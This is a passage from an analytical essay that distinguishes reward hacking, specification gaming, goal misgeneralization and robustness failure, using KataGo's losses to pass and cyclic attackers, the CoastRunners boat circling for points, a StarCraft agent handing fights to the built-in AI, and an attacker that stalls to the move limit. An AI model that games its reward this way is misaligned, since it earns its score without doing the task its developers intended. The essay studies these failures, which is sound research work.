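Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that makes the charge more precise. They compare a proxy, which is the reward the program trains on, with the true reward, which measures what people want. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If J₁ is the average return by the proxy and J₂ the average return by the true reward, there must be two policies π and π′ for which

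J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose a developer has three versions of a Go program (the numbers in this example are invented). The proxy is the win rate against a fixed group of opponents from self-play, because each version would win half its games against an exact copy of itself. The true reward is the worst-case win rate, meaning the win rate against the best attacker anyone can train on a fixed budget.

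| Version | Self-play win rate | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 5% |

Replacing A with B improves both win rates. Replacing B with C raises the self-play win rate by 10 points but lowers the worst-case win rate by 35, so the two measures are hackable. If training could produce only A and B, the measures would be unhackable. Whether they are hackable therefore depends on which policies training can produce.

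The definition also assumes a fixed environment, and a new opponent is strictly speaking a new environment. One way around this is to have a random draw before each game decide whether the program meets a self-play opponent or one particular attacker, without telling the program which. The proxy counts only wins over self-play opponents and the true reward counts only wins over the attacker, so both rewards apply to the same environment. This works only for a single attacker. The definition doesn't cover a true worst case, in which each version of the program faces a new attacker.

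Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy is hackable if a program may randomise its actions freely. The only exceptions are when the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order, or when one of them rates all policies equally. In their example, a robot's owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each room at 1, but the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

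If the robot cleaned only the attic, and only on half of all days, it would average 0.5 by both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleaned only the kitchen, but did so every day, it would average 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward. The attic policy therefore scores higher by the proxy, even though the kitchen policy is better for the owner.

Calling a reward hackable is therefore a fairly weak criticism. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most practical rewards as hackable to some degree. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

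Two versions of KataGo come close to a real example. The version with a rule against early passing won 45.6 percent of games against the ordinary version without search, while an identical copy would win 50 percent. Against the pass attacker, the ordinary version won 1 game in 1,048 and the version with the rule won all 1,000. Removing the rule therefore improves ordinary results slightly but makes KataGo lose almost every game to this attacker. However, both versions lost every game to the cyclic attacker when they played without search. If the true reward is the result against whichever attacker does better, it is zero for both versions, so removing the rule doesn't lower it and the pair no longer meets the definition.

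The same difficulty applies to KataGo's training history. If self-play sacrificed the aim, some earlier version must have been harder to beat than a later one. But the early versions were weak players that any stronger program could beat, so their worst-case results were presumably terrible too. Self-play seems to have failed to improve those results rather than made them worse. The best evidence of a decline comes from the transformer experiment, in which two programs became more vulnerable to the original cyclic attacker as they got stronger at ordinary Go. That is a decline against only one attacker, though, and other opponents could have beaten the earlier versions.

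*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws a related distinction between falling short of the best possible outcome and doing worse than if nobody had used the program. KataGo falls far short of unexploitable play, but people who review their games with it are still better off than without it.

### What the attacker's makers wanted

Only the attacker's reward rises in these games. It makes legal moves and wins under the rules, but Wang and colleagues write that their attackers "do not win by playing Go well". Whether the attacker is gaming its specification depends on what its makers wanted.

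Wang and colleagues wanted to find a weakness in KataGo, not to train a strong all-round player, so the attacker did what they intended.

Suppose another team had trained the same attacker with the same reward, hoping that practice against KataGo would produce a great Go player. The program and its moves would be exactly the same, and it would still beat KataGo and lose to novices. But for this team, it would be a clear case of specification gaming, because the program would earn a high reward with almost none of the intended skill.

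One of the later attackers, the gift attacker, did game the researchers' specification by learning to stall until games reached the move limit. They had to penalise the stalling, but the gift trick itself was the sort of weakness they were looking for.

### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

Another possibility is that KataGo has learned the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that ran skilfully to the end of the level. KataGo plays superbly, but as if nobody could capture a large ring of stones. One could say it plays skilfully to win a slightly different game, which was almost indistinguishable from Go in training.

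*Goal Misgeneralization* sets conditions for this diagnosis. The program must keep its skills in the new situation, and its behaviour must fit some other goal that it achieves almost as well as possible. It must also be able to achieve the intended goal there, at least after a little more training. If it can't, the failure is one of capability.

One experiment in the paper shows the difference. A program learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and kept losing points, even though its input included its past rewards and so gave it the information it needed to detect the mistake.

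KataGo's defeats look more like misjudgments of the board than specification gaming. In most of the games it lost, it predicted a win with more than 99 percent confidence until shortly before the capture. If it had evaluated the position correctly but been optimizing for something other than a win, it should have predicted its own defeat and played on anyway.

Giving KataGo more search is a better test than looking at its predictions alone, because the CoinRun agent's value network was wrong too. If KataGo had the wrong goal, deeper search should only help it pursue that goal. In positions selected by a Go expert, deeper search often led it to a winning move. KataGo responded to the danger once it detected it, while the program in the sphere game kept following its partner despite repeated penalties.

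This is partly due to KataGo's design. Its search follows predictions fitted in training to actual game results, so it is unlikely to pursue a different goal, but the predictions can still be wrong. KataGo also probably could not defend rings in general after a little more training, since new attackers beat versions that had trained on ring positions.

If the network is wrong about a whole family of positions, it may lack a concept. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that its author had been certain that a strong Go program must have a robust grasp of liberties and of living and dead groups. It concludes from the attack that KataGo had learned something similar that worked in training but failed under attack, and takes this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. David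 Wu also calls the error a "misgeneralization", but he means a method of counting liberties that fails on rings, and doesn't mention a wrong goal.

The explainer left open whether KataGo had nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs, or had so many errors that an attacker could always find another. The repairs since then suggest something in between. Most of the later attacks still used rings, so the errors are fairly concentrated, but KataGo has not learned the idea that lets a person who understands one of these attacks deal with the rest.

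### Four questions about four failures

Asking what would repair the failure makes it easier to choose a label. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, similarly recommends that researchers who report reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole.

The table applies four questions to two cases from video games and two from Go. Some answers are judgements, because nobody has tried every repair.

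| Question | CoastRunners boat | StarCraft hand-over | Pass attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reward rose? | The boat's | The learning units' | The attacker's | The attacker's |
| Would a corrected reward help? | Probably | Possibly | Only if it changed who had won | No |
| Would a corrected game program help? | Only by changing a game that worked as intended | Yes | Yes, if it removed dead stones | No |
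| Would more varied opponents help? | No | No | Probably | Partly |

If OpenAI had rewarded the boat only for finishing, circling would have earned nothing, although the program might have needed a long time to learn the course. The boat also couldn't have kept scoring by circling if the targets hadn't reappeared. Stronger rival boats wouldn't have made the targets worth any less.

In StarCraft, the developers stopped the hand-over to the built-in AI by changing what happened at the boundary. They could also have penalised leaving, as the hide-and-seek developers did, so the question about the reward has no clear answer. A different enemy wouldn't have removed the incentive to hand over as long as the built-in AI fought it better than beginners could.

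The cyclic attack is the clearest robustness failure. The software worked correctly, and the reward went to the player who had won under any rules of Go. Training on new positions and against new opponents helped, but only until someone trained another attacker.

For the pass attack, the answer about opponents rests on indirect evidence, namely that the attacker's own network learned to judge these positions accurately.

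*Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to record measures of actual task performance separately from the training reward, because reward hacking can raise the reward without improving performance. A record of finished races would have exposed the boat's reward hacking. In StarCraft, a record of battles won would have looked fine, but the developers needed to know who had done the fighting. KataGo's results against people and other programs would also have looked excellent, but only matches against an opponent who had prepared for it revealed its weakness.

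### Why the pass attack sits on the border

The pass attack is hard to classify because the scoring rule is part of the game program and also decides the reward. If the software removed dead stones before counting, as human players do, KataGo would win the same games with the same moves. This is not true of the attack that captures a ring of KataGo's stones, because no reasonable scoring rule would undo the capture.

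KataGo lost under the computer scoring used in these games. Wu estimated that this exact rule set made up a few percent of its training data, or as much as 10 to 20 percent counting rule sets whose differences shouldn't matter here. Although KataGo had seldom seen boards full of hopeless enemy stones, it had plenty of practice with this kind of scoring, so its defeats were a robustness failure.

By human convention, KataGo didn't fail. On this view, the scoring rule is a faulty specification of Go, and the attacker games it. KataGo has an extra output that predicts which stones are dead, so it can propose them for removal when it plays on Go servers.

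Both descriptions are accurate, but they call for different fixes. A developer who wants KataGo to win under computer scoring has to teach it when to pass or, as the researchers did, forbid it to pass early. A developer who wants it to play by human convention can leave its moves alone and change the scoring.

### What depends on the label

A developer who mislabels a failure may try the wrong fix, such as rewriting the rules of Go to address KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack, or training against new opponents to correct the boat's behavior. Mislabeling can also distort statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate. For the same reason, a count of specification gaming that included the cyclic attack would be a poor measure of how well developers write rewards.

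The dispute over whether the choice of opponents belongs to the specification is mostly about what the word "specification" means. Krakovna, Leike, Everitt and Legg co-wrote both the 2017 paper that lists adversaries under robustness and the 2020 article that counts the training environment as part of the specification. Under either definition, a developer will try to improve the opponents. The argument about the attacker is also resolved once someone states what its makers wanted.

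Whether KataGo has a wrong goal or a wrong belief matters because the two explanations predict different effects from deeper search. Researchers also disagree about why KataGo's belief is wrong. If the self-play objective is the cause, training for low exploitability should reduce the weakness without targeting rings specifically. Rings should remain a problem under such training if the cause is how networks learn to count liberties.

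Wang and colleagues mention several methods that might be more robust, including regret minimisation, training with a population of opponents, and the method behind DeepNash, which handles a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times the size of Go's. The transformer experiment replaced the network but kept self-play. No one seems to have published an experiment on full-sized Go that keeps KataGo's convolutional network and trains it with one of these methods instead of self-play.
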